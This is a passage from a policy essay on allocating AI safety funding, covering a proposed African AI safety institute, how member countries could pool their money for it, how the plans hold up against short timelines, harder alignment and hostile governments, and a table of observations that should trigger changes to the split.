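A country that can afford only six people cannot build a testing laboratory, but several countries could share one. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI safety institute for the whole continent. It would test models developed in Africa, study the region's risks, help governments and regulators manage them, and represent African priorities in international discussions. It would also seek the computing power to evaluate frontier models, which is scarce in Africa because the continent hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

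The need is clear. In a survey of 41 African countries, only 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Kenya was the only one with evidence of government policy, government action and work by outside groups. The survey's data end in November 2023, and some countries have made progress since. South Africa, for example, published a draft national policy framework in 2024 with a provisional section on safety and security.

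Suppose twenty countries each paid $250,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one technical post at the rate used above. Their combined $5 million would fund about 14 posts, or more at local salaries. The countries could share draft laws, tests in African languages and the analysis of incidents. They could also bargain as a group with AI companies, which Segun and colleagues suggest doing through a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years.

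The institute could not enforce any country's laws, so the six officials in the example would still be needed. They would bring local problems to the institute and act on its findings. Many countries already have authorities that could help them, since 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data-protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

Pooling also has drawbacks. Countries may argue about where to put the institute, and a government could use its published work without paying. Members could reduce this free-riding by reserving some services for contributors, such as an adviser who can fly out within a day of an incident.

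Surveillance is a more serious concern. Segun and colleagues propose an early-warning system that would watch social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and organised disinformation. They also describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and a Nigerian request for access that would let officials delete Twitter posts. Governments could misuse an early-warning system in the same way. The institute should be able to publish warnings but have no power to remove posts or identify the people who wrote them.

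### Testing the plans against bad news

**Short timelines.** Suppose AI systems capable of catastrophic harm may arrive within two years. A four-year campaign for a new law would finish too late, and so would most doctorates. If this halves the value of both kinds of work, the model's split does not change, because it depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, but the projects within each budget should change a great deal.

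The adopter should work on faster security fixes and incident response first, and leave its new statute until later. The hub should pay existing teams to improve monitoring of AI agents and repeat important safety experiments, instead of funding new doctoral places. The country with almost no field should make sure its main hospitals and banks can quickly switch off or isolate an AI system.

**Harder alignment.** If alignment is harder than expected but researchers are still making progress, more work would help and *b* rises. At *b* = 20, the adopter cuts governance to $8.6 million and the hub puts all its new money into research. If no amount of research is likely to succeed in time, *b* falls sharply. At *b* = 2, the hub puts the whole $80 million into governance.

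In the second case, delaying dangerous systems becomes more urgent, so the hub should move money towards verification and diplomacy. It should keep some alignment research going, because in Gan's model a delay reduces risk only if safety knowledge keeps growing. The adopter has little power to slow foreign developers alone, so it would do better to join a group of countries that might be able to.

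**A hostile new government.** Ministers who dislike AI regulation could quickly abolish the adopter's central team. They would find it harder to remove forty people who work inside the health, finance and cybersecurity regulators and help with those regulators' ordinary duties. The adopter should therefore place most of its staff in these regulators from the second year.

The hub's government laboratory is its investment most exposed to political change. In the plan above, the laboratory takes about 30% of the technical budget, so most of the research could continue if ministers closed it, provided that universities and non-profits already held signed grants. The hub should stagger the end dates of these grants so that a new government cannot cancel the programme by letting them all expire at once.

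A country with six specialists could lose all of them in a week. A regional institute would at least keep their tests, training materials and contacts, and might employ one or two of them until the politics changed. The country should pay its contribution two years at a time if its budget rules allow.

### When to change the split

A funder should write down now which observations would change its mind. Otherwise, it can interpret almost any news as support for the plan it already has.

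| Observation | Change to make |
|---|---|
| A regulator or court forces a leading developer to train or test its models differently | Move money towards enforcement, especially in EU member states |
| A leading developer adopts an outside group's safety method in a commercial model | Move money towards similar technical research |
| The world's technical effort available to the country doubles to $400 million a year | Raise the hub's new governance spending from $7.3 million to about $25 million |
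| AI systems match experts on alignment problems whose answers only a person can judge | Stop adding junior research posts, and pay for computing and experienced reviewers |
| The US and China begin talks on a limit that inspectors could check | Hire verification engineers and negotiators together |
| A third of the posts on one side stay empty for nine months | Move that money to grants or a shared institute |

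The world's technical effort could double fairly soon. If Resolution, the new alignment non-profit, spent its $160 million grant over four years, it alone would add $40 million a year. A funder should therefore update *t₀* at every review.

Announcements alone should not change the split. The September 2026 pact between the White House and six companies, for example, does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, as Gan points out. If the companies accepted a binding limit, a government would have much more reason to pay for ways to check compliance.

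The first full review should be on 1 October 2027. By then, the European Commission will have had its enforcement powers for 14 months, and New York's law will have been in force for nine months. California should also have published its first yearly summary of incident reports. The funder should repeat the review every October. Between reviews, it should change the split only if one of the observations in the table occurs, because regulators and laboratories can't plan their work if their budgets change with every new model.
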